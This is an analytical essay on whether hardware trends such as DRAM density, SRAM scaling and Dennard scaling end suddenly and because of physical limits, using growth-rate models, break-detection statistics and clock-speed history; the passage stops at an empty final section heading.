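# Do hardware trends end suddenly? SRAM, DRAM and the role of physical limits

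## The claim and the hardware trends behind it

Forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have usually extrapolate a hardware trend, such as the steady rise in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. No such trend lasts forever, so a forecast also includes a guess, often unstated, about how the trend will end. In December 2021, Veedrac, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, offered a general answer to how trends end. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's retrospective, restates it: "When trends stop, they seem to do so suddenly, and because of physical constraints."

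This was a supporting point in an essay about whether computing hardware still had room to grow. It rested on two cases, both involving the physics of very small electrical parts.

### Transistors, nodes and doubling times

A transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal control whether another can pass. A handful of them make a circuit that can add or compare two bits, and a modern processor has billions. Manufacturers print transistors onto discs of silicon, called wafers, and cut the wafers into chips, so smaller transistors let them fit more on each wafer. The usual measure of this shrinking is density, the number of transistors per square millimetre.

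The shrinking comes in generations, which the industry calls nodes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, has nodes named N5, N3 and N2. The numbers are only names, not lengths in nanometres, and density can increase a lot or very little from one node to the next.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. According to LessWrong's topic page *Moore's Law*, the Intel founder Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that the number that could cheaply be put on a chip was doubling every year. He had four data points and expected the rate to hold for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The popular figure of 18 months comes from a different claim, by the Intel executive David House, about overall chip performance. The doubling is a regularity that engineers have kept up, and no law of physics requires it.

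Anything that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If D₀ is the density today and T the doubling time, the density after t years is

D(t) = D₀ × 2^(t/T).

On a graph with a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, meaning a constant percentage gain each year. A doubling time of 2.5 years means a gain of about 32% a year and a factor of 16 over a decade. A doubling time of two years means 41% a year and a factor of 32 over a decade. Small differences in T compound quickly, so a slowdown matters to a forecaster even if the trend hasn't ended.

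Computers store the data they are working on mainly in two kinds of memory. SRAM (static random-access memory) holds each bit in a circuit, usually of six transistors, whose output feeds back into its input to preserve the state while the power is on. It is fast and sits on the processor chip, close to the circuits that use the data. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds each bit as electric charge on a capacitor, accessed through a single transistor. This takes far less room per bit, so DRAM serves as the main memory, typically on separate chips. When an AI model runs, most of its numerical weights usually stay in DRAM while the processor works on a small portion of them in SRAM.

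SRAM and DRAM relate differently to Moore's law. SRAM uses the same kind of transistors as the rest of the processor, so it counts towards the processor's density and can lower it. DRAM is made on its own specialised nodes and follows a separate trend.

### The argument of 2021

Veedrac's essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* appeared on 11 December 2021, according to the LessWrong topic page. Pessimism about chips was common then. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had said that Moore's law was finished. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, warned that logic transistors, which are used for computation rather than memory, were approaching a minimum useful size. A leading-edge chip factory could cost $20 billion. Meanwhile, OpenAI's results with its GPT models had given AI developers a strong reason to want much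 more computing power.

Veedrac's essay replied to this pessimism by arguing that the historical trends were stronger than one would guess before looking at the data, and that the physical limits people cited left far more room than they supposed. Veedrac also argued that even if the shrinking stopped, there was money to build more hardware, and physics set no relevant limit on the size of an AI system as a whole.

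The main evidence was a graph of transistor density on the leading node over 50 years. Veedrac used density because it is a closer measure of what factories can do than the number of transistors on a chip, which depends heavily on how large a chip customers want. The processor in a 2020 iPhone measured 88 square millimetres, Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip 826, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor 46,225. Veedrac read the graph as showing that density had doubled every 2.5 years with remarkably little deviation, despite rising costs and a delay of many years in the machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a method of printing finer patterns.

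The essay's numbers are inconsistent. Fifty years at 2.5 years per doubling is 20 doublings, a factor of about one million, but Veedrac puts the total improvement at more than 30 million times. That would take almost 25 doublings, or one every two years. The essay also gives a gain of around 300 times since the turn of the century, which does fit a doubling time of 2.5 years. If both gains were right, density would have doubled about every 1.7 years before 2000 and more slowly afterwards, so the line would bend. The simplest explanation is that the total is a mistake. The discrepancy matters because much of the argument depends on the line being straight.

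Veedrac's rule of thumb, based on the graph, was to expect a long, steady trend to continue. Because people had wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, Veedrac thought a new prediction deserved attention only if there were better reasons for it than for the old ones. Veedrac added that the law would certainly end one day, perhaps soon and perhaps suddenly.

That caution was based on two trends that had broken down. The first was Dennard scaling, under which transistors had become faster as they shrank. Veedrac concluded from its failure that exponential trends based on physical scaling can end abruptly. The second was in DRAM, whose prices and capacities had improved exponentially until about 2010 and then stagnated, which Veedrac traced to the capacitor.

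Two cases are enough to show that some hardware trends end abruptly because of physical limits. They are weak evidence about how trends end in general, so Veedrac is right to hedge with "seem to". The other trends in the essay provide no evidence about endings because they were still running. They include the speed of graphics processors (GPUs) in games and the bandwidth of Nvidia's links between chips, which roughly doubled with each generation.

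The essay closes by saying that what still holds AI systems back are "limits of practice and limits of insight", which seems to conflict with its claim about physical constraints. The two statements are compatible if a single component can reach a physical limit while engineers find another way to deliver what the component was for. For example, the essay notes that the amount of DRAM on a graphics card rose about tenfold during the decade in which DRAM itself stagnated.

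So the choice of trend matters. The commenter jacob_cannell objected that density was the wrong measure for the essay to use because power already constrained new GPUs. If transistors become twice as dense but no more efficient, a chip does not have enough power to run them all at once. Veedrac answered that GPUs were operating well past their most efficient speed, so a designer could add transistors and run each one more slowly. jacob_cannell also gave a 65% chance of about ten times more operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. In the retrospective, Veedrac reports growth of about 2.9 times so far, an estimate from the AI model Claude that Veedrac plainly does not take too seriously. Chips have also moved much of their work to numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the energy per operation without improving the transistors, so the forecast is hard to grade.

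### The verdict about four years later

Veedrac later graded the essay point by point and wrote that the claim about endings still seems largely true. But Veedrac added that it is not clear how well the claim has held up, and that the details mattered more than expected.

DRAM's growth slowed sharply and suddenly, but it did not end, although the essay had described DRAM as no longer scaling. It continued fairly steadily at roughly a doubling per decade, which was more than Veedrac had expected. That figure is tentative because it comes from what Veedrac calls quick measurements, but the pattern is enough to call the word "stop" into question.

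SRAM seems to fit the claim better, since its density suddenly stopped increasing. Veedrac gives no verdict on SRAM because the halt is too recent for anyone to know what follows. That seems right, given what happened with DRAM. Someone looking at DRAM shortly after its trend broke might well have called it finished, as Veedrac did a decade after the break.

SRAM also gives reason to doubt how well such problems can be foreseen. It now looks like the case most favourable to the claim, yet Veedrac admits to having missed in 2021 how critical the SRAM problem would become. The essay's graph combined all the transistors on a chip into one density figure, and the straight line for the whole chip did not show trouble in one of its parts.

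### Three claims in one

Veedrac's sentence contains two assertions, and the use that forecasters would make of it adds another:

1. Hardware trends end suddenly.
2. The causes of these endings are physical.
3. A forecaster should therefore extend a trend until a specific physical limit comes into view.

The forecasting rule is a reconstruction, not Veedrac's own wording. It combines the claim with the essay's advice to treat a steady trend as the default and to distrust alarms that are no better justified than earlier ones.

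Whether a trend ends suddenly is a separate question from whether physics ends it. A trend could fade over twenty years as it approached a law of nature, or it could stop within one generation because no company would pay for the next factory. Forecasters could detect a gradual ending from the slowing of the trend itself, but to anticipate a sudden economic one they would need to watch manufacturers' investment plans, since calculating the smallest workable transistor would not reveal it. The late arrival of EUV machines is some evidence for Veedrac's side. The delay was a serious non-physical obstacle, and manufacturers worked around it, in part by printing a single layer in several passes with older equipment, with little visible effect on the density trend.

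The forecasting rule also requires that somebody can identify the limit before the trend reaches it, which neither assertion establishes. If trends end suddenly, the trend line shows little sign of the end beforehand, so the warning must come from knowledge of the physics. That knowledge existed for DRAM by 2021, but the trend had broken ten years earlier. Veedrac did not have the equivalent knowledge about SRAM in time.

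The expected limit of a hardware trend can change. In 2021 the IRDS expected the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line of a repeated pattern to the next, to reach 8 nanometres in 2028. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the roadmap now puts that step in 2033 and adds a step to 7 nanometres in 2034. The IRDS attributes part of the delay to other improvements that have made tighter spacing less urgent. For example, manufacturers can move the power wiring to the back of the chip, which saves area without shrinking any critical dimension. Veedrac leaves open whether the later dates mean that scaling has reached a plateau or that engineers keep finding easier gains elsewhere. Either way, a forecaster who used the 2021 roadmap to date the end of scaling would have been at least five years too early.

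## What counts as a sudden ending

Veedrac cited DRAM as one of two cases of trends stopping suddenly, but DRAM's growth slowed abruptly and then continued. Whether DRAM supports the claim depends on what "stop" and "suddenly" mean, and the two need to be measured separately.

Both measurements start from the growth rate. For a quantity x, such as the number of bits per square millimetre, the growth rate is

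g = d(ln x)/dt,

the yearly change in the natural logarithm of x. When x grows exponentially, g is constant and the doubling time is ln 2/g. A measure that grows 100-fold in a decade has g = ln(100)/10 = 0.46 a year and doubles every 1.5 years. One that only doubles in a decade has g = 0.07. The faster rate is realistic for hardware: Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated from 37 years of data that the cost of DRAM fell at 0.45 a year.

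### How fast the pace changes and how much is left

If a trend slows from the faster of those rates to the slower one, it keeps 15% of its old growth rate (0.07 / 0.46). That share is the same whether the slowdown took two years or fifteen, so a description of an ending needs both the share and the time the growth rate took to change.

In a halt, the growth rate falls to about zero within one or two product generations. In a drop in pace, it falls just as quickly but then holds steady above zero. In a gradual slowdown, it declines over many generations, whether or not it reaches zero.

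A trend can slow abruptly and still continue at a lower rate, so someone who says it broke suddenly and someone who says it never ended can both be right. The usual question, whether a trend ended abruptly or gradually, concerns only how long the change took. People who ask it tend to assume that an abrupt change stops all growth, and that if some growth continues the change must have been gradual.

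Both quantities affect how much progress follows. The table shows a measure that had been growing 100-fold a decade and whose growth rate falls linearly from year 0. At the old pace, it would have grown 1,000-fold after 15 years and a million-fold after 30.

| Time the change takes | Share of old pace left | Total growth after 15 years | Total growth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
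| 2 years | 15% | 4.2-fold | 12-fold |
| 15 years | none | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| 15 years | 15% | 53-fold | 150-fold |

Over the first 15 years, how quickly the trend slows matters far more than the pace that survives. A slow ending gives at least 12 times as much growth as a fast one, while the surviving 15% of the pace multiplies growth by less than three. But the surviving pace keeps compounding, so it matters more in longer forecasts.

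### Two models of a ceiling

If x has a maximum L, how quickly the trend ends depends on how early the limit begins to slow growth. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) expresses the growth rate as the initial rate multiplied by a damping function H(x), which falls from 1 to 0 as x approaches L.

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has H = 1 − x/L. Its growth rate is down to 90% of the initial rate when x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and down to 10% when x reaches nine tenths. If t₀ is the time at which x reaches half the ceiling, and g is the initial growth rate, solving the equation gives

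H = 1/(1 + e^(g(t − t₀))).

H falls from 0.9 when g(t − t₀) = −ln 9 to 0.1 when g(t − t₀) = ln 9, which takes 2 ln 9/g, or about 4.4/g years. That is 6.3 doubling times for any logistic curve. The fall takes about 9.5 years at g = 0.46, and almost 16 years for a density that doubles every 2.5 years. If each generation doubles the measure, the change is spread over about six generations, so it is a gradual slowdown.

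A hard cap produces the most abrupt kind of halt. The quantity x grows exponentially until it reaches the ceiling L, and then its growth rate drops to zero instantly.

Sandberg and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a curve that stays exactly exponential until half the ceiling and then slows, with H = 2 − 2x/L. Its growth rate falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value in about 1.4/g years, or two doubling times. That is three years at g = 0.46 and five years for a density that doubles every 2.5 years. With one doubling per generation, this slowdown just qualifies as a halt. A trend can therefore halt without staying exponential all the way to its ceiling, provided the ceiling starts to slow it only when about one doubling is left.

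The models also differ in how early growth visibly slows. A logistic trend has lost a tenth of its growth rate by the time it is 3.3 doublings below the ceiling. In the intermediate case, growth does not slow until one doubling remains, and under a hard cap it does not slow at all before the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that, for intermediate curves, even infinitely many noise-free data points from below half the ceiling would not reveal where the ceiling is.

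Fitting an S-curve anyway produces a biased answer. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar bias, in which a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. A forecaster who applied this method every few years to a continuing exponential trend could predict its imminent end each time. Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is knowledge of the process itself, which for hardware means knowing what sets the ceiling, L.

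In both models growth ends at zero, so neither produces a drop in pace. But a drop is easy to explain if progress has more than one source. Suppose that smaller parts raise density by 0.39 a year and better layouts raise it by 0.07. The two gains multiply, so their growth rates add up to 0.46. If the parts then reach a hard cap while the layouts keep improving, the growth rate of density falls at once from 0.46 to 0.07.

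### The measure and the axis

Because growth rates add, the same history can have several different endings, depending on which measure the forecaster plots. Engineers can measure progress in memory by the area of the bit cell, which stores a single bit, or by macro density, the number of bits per square millimetre of a whole memory block, including the circuits that read and write the cells. Buyers may care more about chip capacity or cost per bit.

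Macro density is the share of the block that the cells occupy, divided by the area of one cell. It can keep rising after the cell stops shrinking if the surrounding circuits take up less room. Capacity per chip is this density multiplied by the chip's memory area, and cost per bit is the cost per square millimetre divided by the density.

Suppose density growth has dropped to about 7% a year, and the cost of making a square millimetre rises at the same rate. Cost per bit then stops falling. If the manufacturer also enlarges the chip at that rate, capacity doubles about every five years. It is therefore accurate to report a drop in pace for density, a halt for cost per bit, and continued growth for capacity.

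The measures can also differ in timing. Cell area changes only when a new node arrives, while average price changes more smoothly because buyers move from old products to new ones over several years. A halt in cell area might therefore appear in prices as a gradual slowdown.

The choice of axis also affects whether a trend appears to change pace. On a logarithmic axis, the slope shows the growth rate, so a change in slope is a change of pace. On a linear axis, the slope shows the absolute change, so steady shrinking looks like a slowdown and steady growth looks like an acceleration. For example, a cell whose area halves with every node goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the line appears to level off even though the pace hasn't changed. Density doubles with every node over the same period, and its line gets steeper.

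*Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends* (Adrian, 2025), an article on a vendor's website, shows both illusions in one industry. The data come from prototype DRAM chips that manufacturers presented at a major circuits conference between 1998 and 2023. On a linear axis, the DRAM node size appears to shrink quickly until 2010 and then barely change, while density looks flat until about 2010 and rises sharply after 2014. On logarithmic axes both lines are nearly straight, with node size halving about every seven years and density growing by a factor of about 1.23 a year.

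The article's point about axes follows from arithmetic, but its DRAM figures are less reliable. A yearly growth factor of 1.23 means eightfold growth in a decade, while Veedrac's rough measurements show twofold growth. The difference between conference prototypes and products on sale may not explain such a large gap. Adrian also reports that the largest capacity per chip doubled in eight years but gives the yearly factor as 1.32, when doubling in eight years requires only 1.09.

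Using a logarithmic axis also affects what looks like a slowdown. If a measure gains ten units every year, it grows by 10% when it stands at 100 and by 5% when it stands at 200. By the definitions above, this is a gradual slowdown, although a linear graph would show steady progress. Growth rates are the right choice for judging Veedrac's claim because the forecasts that depend on it extrapolate percentage gains.

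### Why recent endings are hard to classify

A statistical curve called the bent cable matches the two quantities almost exactly. It consists of two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. Khan, Chiu and Dubin (2012), in *Therapeutic hypothermia*, used it to study how the body temperature of 38 rats changed during heavy blood loss. When the curve is fitted to the logarithm of a hardware measure, the slopes of the lines are the old and new growth rates, and the width of the bend is the time the change took, with a width of zero giving a sharp corner.

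The rats had both abrupt and gradual transitions, and about 39% were gradual. Khan and colleagues had at least 127 temperature readings for every animal. Even with records like these, *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression* (2010) includes subjects that neither a bend nor a corner could fit. A series on chip manufacturing gets only one new point per node. If a change lasts one or two generations, the bend contains hardly any points, so its width can't be measured. The definitions of a halt and a drop in pace therefore treat all changes lasting up to two generations as equally sudden.

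The remaining growth rate is also hard to measure. Suppose a new node arrives every 2.5 years and lands above or below the trend line with an illustrative typical scatter of 0.15 in the natural logarithm, or about 16%. A halt (g = 0) is then hard to distinguish from a drop to twofold growth a decade (g = 0.069), because a trend growing at the latter rate gains 19% per node, hardly more than the scatter.

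It takes at least three nodes after the break, or about eight years, to tell the two endings apart. The standard error of a fitted growth rate is the scatter divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the date of each point and t̄ is the average date. With the last node on the old trend and two new ones, the sum is 12.5 and the standard error is 0.042. The growth rates for the two endings are 1.6 standard errors apart, short of the customary two. A third new node raises the sum to 31.25 and cuts the standard error to 0.027, which puts the rates 2.6 standard errors apart.

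By contrast, a forecaster can detect a break in the trend almost immediately, years before knowing whether the trend has halted. At g = 0.46, the next node should be about three times better than the last. If it is no better, it falls more than five standard errors short. For a density that doubles with each node, the shortfall is still more than three standard errors. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) developed formal tests for changes at the end of a series, which can be used even when the new period contains only one observation.

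The eight-year wait depends heavily on the assumed scatter. Halving the scatter would shorten the wait to two nodes, or five years, and doubling it would extend the wait to five nodes. A long, regular earlier trend could also shorten the wait by fixing the level from which the new trend starts. If that level and the date of the break were known exactly, two nodes would be enough even with a scatter of 0.15.

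A more serious problem is that deviations may not be independent. The calculation assumes that one node landing above the line doesn't help predict where the next will land. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which every shock carries forward into all later years. Their model forecast costs better than a fixed trend line with temporary errors. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the standard error of the growth rate after T years is K/√T. They estimate K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. It would take 48 years to distinguish zero growth from a doubling every decade with the transistor figure, and 120 years with the DRAM figure.

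Those waits are probably too long for a trend that has already slowed. The figures describe costs, which probably move with the market more than a cell's dimensions do, and some of the noise may come from breaks in the data, which the model does not treat separately. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve slowly have smaller shocks. For a technology that improves twofold a decade, their fitted line implies a K of about 0.07, which would reduce the wait to less than five years. But the line compares different technologies, so a single technology may not become more regular when it slows down.

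Research on short series in other fields mostly supports caution. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) notes that two points on each side of a break are the minimum for estimating a change of slope, and that published rules of thumb range from six to twelve. At 2.5 years per node, six nodes would take 15 years. In the simulations in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025), series with ten points in total consistently gave unreliable estimates.

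Fewer points can be enough when each one is precise. Van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated school test results and could detect a 30% change in slope with eight points and 500 pupils. Hardware has only part of this advantage. A manufacturer can state the area of a cell almost exactly, but the scatter around the trend comes from uneven steps between nodes, and a larger sample won't average that out.

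All these calculations also assume the date of the break is known. In practice, someone has usually picked the date by looking at a graph for where the line seems to bend. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) explain in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* that this overstates the evidence, because a random series will nearly always seem to bend somewhere. They tested whether global warming had sped up since the 1970s. The warming rate was 53% higher after 2012 than before, but because the date was not known in advance, it would have had to be over 100% higher to count as significant. When they ignored the tendency of warm years to follow warm years, their method found false breaks.

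Changes near the end of a series were the hardest to detect. With nine years of data after the break, the warming rate would have had to change by 133% to be detected, so even a complete halt, which is a 100% change, could not have been confirmed. Hardware trends are much steeper relative to their noise, so a halt from full speed is easier to detect.

A trend may have changed even if the change is not yet detectable. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* quotes one researcher who describes wide agreement that warming has detectably accelerated, but Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, still urges caution.

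Beaulieu and colleagues add that a smaller change becomes detectable if independent evidence fixes its date. For a memory technology, the design of the cell could provide that evidence. An engineer who knows which dimension stopped shrinking, and why, can date the break without choosing it from the graph. The engineer may also be able to judge whether any growth is left without waiting for three more nodes.

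## What makes a limit physical, and the end of Dennard scaling

Whether a break supports Veedrac also depends on its cause. A trend that stops because the next step costs too much would count against a claim about physical constraints. In the case of Dennard scaling, one of Veedrac's two examples, physics explains why transistors could not keep getting faster without running hotter, but cost had much to do with when manufacturers gave up.

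### Laws, precision and cost

Some limits come from laws of nature and the properties of materials. Electrons in a warm chip move at random, and the energy of that motion corresponds to a thermal voltage of about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature, whatever the size of the transistor. An insulator breaks down and conducts if the electric field across it gets too strong, and no layer can be thinner than an atom.

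Other limits come from the precision of manufacturing. An etching machine may fail to cut a narrow hole straight, a lithography machine may print a pattern slightly out of line with the layer below, and transistors with the same design never come out exactly alike. Cost can also be a limit, when a company knows how to make a better part but expects customers won't pay for it.

There is no sharp boundary between these kinds of limit, as the history of the gate insulator shows. In a transistor, current flows from a source to a drain through a channel of silicon. A third electrode, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. A thinner insulator gives the gate better control of the current.

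At first the difficulty was manufacturing precision. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) calculated that a transistor with a one-micrometre channel needed an insulator 20 nanometres thick. They then changed the design to allow a 35-nanometre insulator, which factories could make more reliably.

By 2006 manufacturers could make gate insulators only about a nanometre thick, but electrons passed straight through them by quantum tunnelling. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, wrote that the thinning had ended unless a new class of insulators succeeded. These "high-κ" materials give the gate the same control from a thicker layer. Intel began selling processors with such an insulator in 2007, so research and money overcame a limit that came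 from a law of nature.

The next obstacle would have remained even with a perfect insulator, because the charge in the channel lies slightly below the surface of the silicon. In one of the 2006 simulations, this had the same effect as adding 0.45 nanometres to an insulator with an equivalent thickness of 0.5 nanometres. Overcoming this required a transistor of a different shape, with gates on two sides of the channel or all around it. The decision to adopt one depended partly on how much it would cost to make.

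A limit is physical if more money or better tools would not remove it. Otherwise, it is a limit of precision or cost. The answer depends on which materials and designs the engineer has to keep. Tunnelling is a physical limit on thinning silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, but not on transistors, which can use other insulators. It also matters whether more money would restore the old growth rate or only buy a single improvement, because after a single improvement an exponential trend will reach the limit again within a few generations.

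### How Dennard scaling worked

Dennard and his colleagues at IBM wanted to shrink a transistor without spoiling its behaviour. Their recipe divides every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor k. It also multiplies the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k, so that the electrically depleted regions around the source and drain shrink in proportion. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and charge moves through the channel at the same speed.

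The other properties follow from this:

- Capacitance, the charge a gate needs per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- Current is proportional to the square of the voltage above the switching point, divided by the insulator's thickness. The square falls by k² and the thickness by k, so current also falls by k.
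- Delay, the time a transistor takes to charge the next one, is voltage times capacitance divided by current. It falls by k, so circuits can run k times faster.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
- Each transistor takes up k² less area, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

With k = 1.4, a new generation has twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40% faster, and the chip is no harder to cool.

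Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe by building transistors with k = 5. When they divided the current and voltage scales by five, the curves for the small transistor nearly matched those for the large one. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, since they did not know the channel lengths precisely. But the voltage at which the transistor turned on had also fallen by a factor of five, as predicted.

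The paper described some properties that scaling would not improve. Thinner wires have more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a scaled-down wire as before, even though the transistors at each end are faster. Smaller transistors also do not switch off more sharply, which mattered more for what followed.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold, but it never turns off completely. Some electrons in the source always have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier that the gate creates. The number that can do so falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so the leakage current of a switched-off transistor is

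I_off ∝ 10^(−V_t/S),

where V_t is the threshold voltage and S is the reduction in threshold that multiplies leakage by ten. Even with perfect control by the gate, S can't be smaller than the thermal voltage times ln 10. That is 60 mV at room temperature and 74 mV at 100 °C.

Real transistors leak more than ideal ones. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that leakage in a hot chip rises tenfold for about every 100 mV cut from the threshold voltage. The scaled-down transistor of 1974 had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Two generations of ideal scaling would halve that to 0.2 volts and multiply the leakage about a hundredfold.

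If designers had lowered the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, circuits would have slowed down, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that once the threshold is fixed, changing the supply voltage trades speed against energy.

Designers chose the threshold voltage as a trade-off, not because they met a hard limit at a particular value. Lowering it increased leakage but saved switching energy, because the circuit could reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the best compromise came when leakage power was about 30% of switching power. Up to that point, designers deliberately accepted more leakage because doing so reduced total power.

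High-performance chips reached this optimum at the 90-nanometre node, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering both voltages again for the next generation would increase the total power needed for a given performance. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage had already been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre node, and that the slowdown had begun one node earlier in the fastest processors.

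The effect on heat follows from the formula for switching power. Power density is the number of transistors per unit area, times the capacitance of each, times the voltage squared, times the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second). The table shows how each factor changes in one generation, with the value for k = 1.4 in brackets.

| Factor | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage and clock fixed |
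|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | k² (2.0) | k² (2.0) | k² (2.0) |
| Capacitance | 1/k (0.7) | 1/k (0.7) | 1/k (0.7) |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² (0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | k (1.4) | k (1.4) | 1 |
| Power density | 1 | k² (2.0) | k (1.4) |

If the voltage stays fixed and the clock speed keeps rising, a 100-watt chip of constant size becomes a 200-watt chip after one generation and a 400-watt chip after two. Freezing the clock speed reduces those figures to 140 and 200 watts, but power still grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Horowitz and colleagues listed three ways to offset this growth: lowering the voltage slowly, leaving more of the transistors idle at any moment, or making the chips smaller.

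### The clock-speed record

The public noticed the change through clock speed. On 14 October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4, the leading desktop processor of the time. This ended a run that had begun with the 5 MHz Intel 8088 in 1979. Gruener calculated in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that clock speeds had increased more than 750-fold in those 25 years.

The later points in the record come from three sources. Intel (2001) described the new Pentium 4 as a design for 1.5 GHz and above, and Intel's *Specification Update* added a 3.2 GHz version in June 2003. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014) gives the last two points, a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 from November 2004 and the Core i7-4790K from June 2014. As far as the article's writer knew, the i7-4790K was the first Intel desktop design since the 2004 chip with a standard speed of 4 GHz.

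| Date | Clock speed | Node | Growth rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.005 GHz | 3,000 nm | |
| Early 2001 | 1.5 GHz | 180 nm | 0.26 a year |
| June 2003 | 3.2 GHz | 130 nm | 0.32 a year |
| November 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 90 nm | 0.12 a year |
| June 2014 | 4.0 GHz | 22 nm | 0.005 a year |

The growth rate fell from its highest value to almost nothing in about two generations, which makes this a halt. The 2014 chip had about 11 times as many transistors as the 2004 one and a lower power rating (88 watts against 115), so designers had used the newer technology in other ways. Some processors run faster. IBM was selling chips that ran above 5 GHz by 2014, and recent Intel desktop chips reach about 6 GHz in short bursts. But even 6 GHz amounts to growth of less than 3% a year since 2004.

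Few people outside the industry expected this. Semiconductor Engineering reports that predictions from 2002 had processors reaching 30 GHz by 2010, which is about what the growth rate of 2001 to 2003 would have produced. After the cancellation, The Register (2004) still predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006, eight years before it did.

Intel gave no technical reason for the cancellation at the time. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that a spokesman called it the right decision for Intel and its customers, while an outside analyst suggested heat and power were the cause. There is still good evidence that heat was a factor. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade publication, connected the cancellation to rising leakage and the end of constant power density. Intel had already shelved the Pentium 4's planned successor in May 2004, which TweakTown says was heading for 7 GHz. In Semiconductor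 Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, Roddy Urquhart of the processor company Codasip attributes the loss of that chip to thermal problems.

Processors kept getting faster at running ordinary programs after 2004, but the gains slowed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), performance on standard tests had grown by more than 50% a year until about then. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) estimates that programs that do one thing at a time ran 28 times faster in 2004 than in 1996, and that speed rose another 4.6-fold in the next eight years. The logarithmic growth rate therefore fell from 0.42 to 0.19 a year, or to nearly half its earlier level. The estimate is rough because it relies on a trend line drawn by eye.

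The same event therefore stopped clock speeds from rising but only slowed the growth in performance, because a processor can also improve by doing more work in each clock cycle or keeping more data close at hand. Performance was still improving when The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plotted 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024 and asked what could be driving the increase now that clock speeds had stopped rising.

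### Could money have removed the limit?

The thermal voltage is a physical limit by this test, since no tool can change it at a given temperature. But companies could have spent money to work around it with more uniform transistors, colder chips, or better ways of carrying heat away. Some of the 2006 estimates can be used to compare these options with a generation of Dennard scaling. An ideal generation divides power by k² and delay by k, so it divides the energy per operation by k³, or about 2.7.

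Better manufacturing would have helped less than that. The threshold voltage typically had a spread of 100 mV across chips, so designers had to allow for some that leaked too much and others that ran too slowly. Dennard and colleagues estimated that a chip without this spread could use half the energy per operation at the same performance. By that estimate, perfect control of the threshold would have gained about 0.7 of a generation.

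Cooling lowers the thermal voltage itself. Dennard and colleagues reported an experiment in which circuits redesigned for −50 °C needed 2.5 times less energy for a given delay than ordinary ones at 100 °C. That saving equals about 0.9 of a generation of scaling, before counting the energy used for refrigeration. They suggested lowering the temperature along with the dimensions in future generations, which would in principle let voltages fall again. But with k = 1.4 and a start at 100 °C, the fifth generation would have to run colder than liquid nitrogen. The 1974 paper had already set this option aside because cold silicon conducts better, so the current would no longer scale correctly.

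A company could also remove the heat faster, for example by pumping liquid through tiny grooves in the back of the chip. If that allowed ten times the power density, and power density doubled with every generation, chips would reach the new limit in fewer than four generations.

None of these measures would have restored the old growth rate for long, so it is fair to call the end of Dennard scaling physical. Physical limits would eventually have stopped clock speeds from rising, but the price of cooling a desktop computer largely determined when they stopped. No physical law set the limit at 3.8 GHz or 115 watts. According to the National Research Council, higher clock speeds needed more power, and chips already used so much that any increase was "questionable from an economic perspective". With more expensive cooling, clock speeds could have risen for several more years.

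### How much of it was sudden

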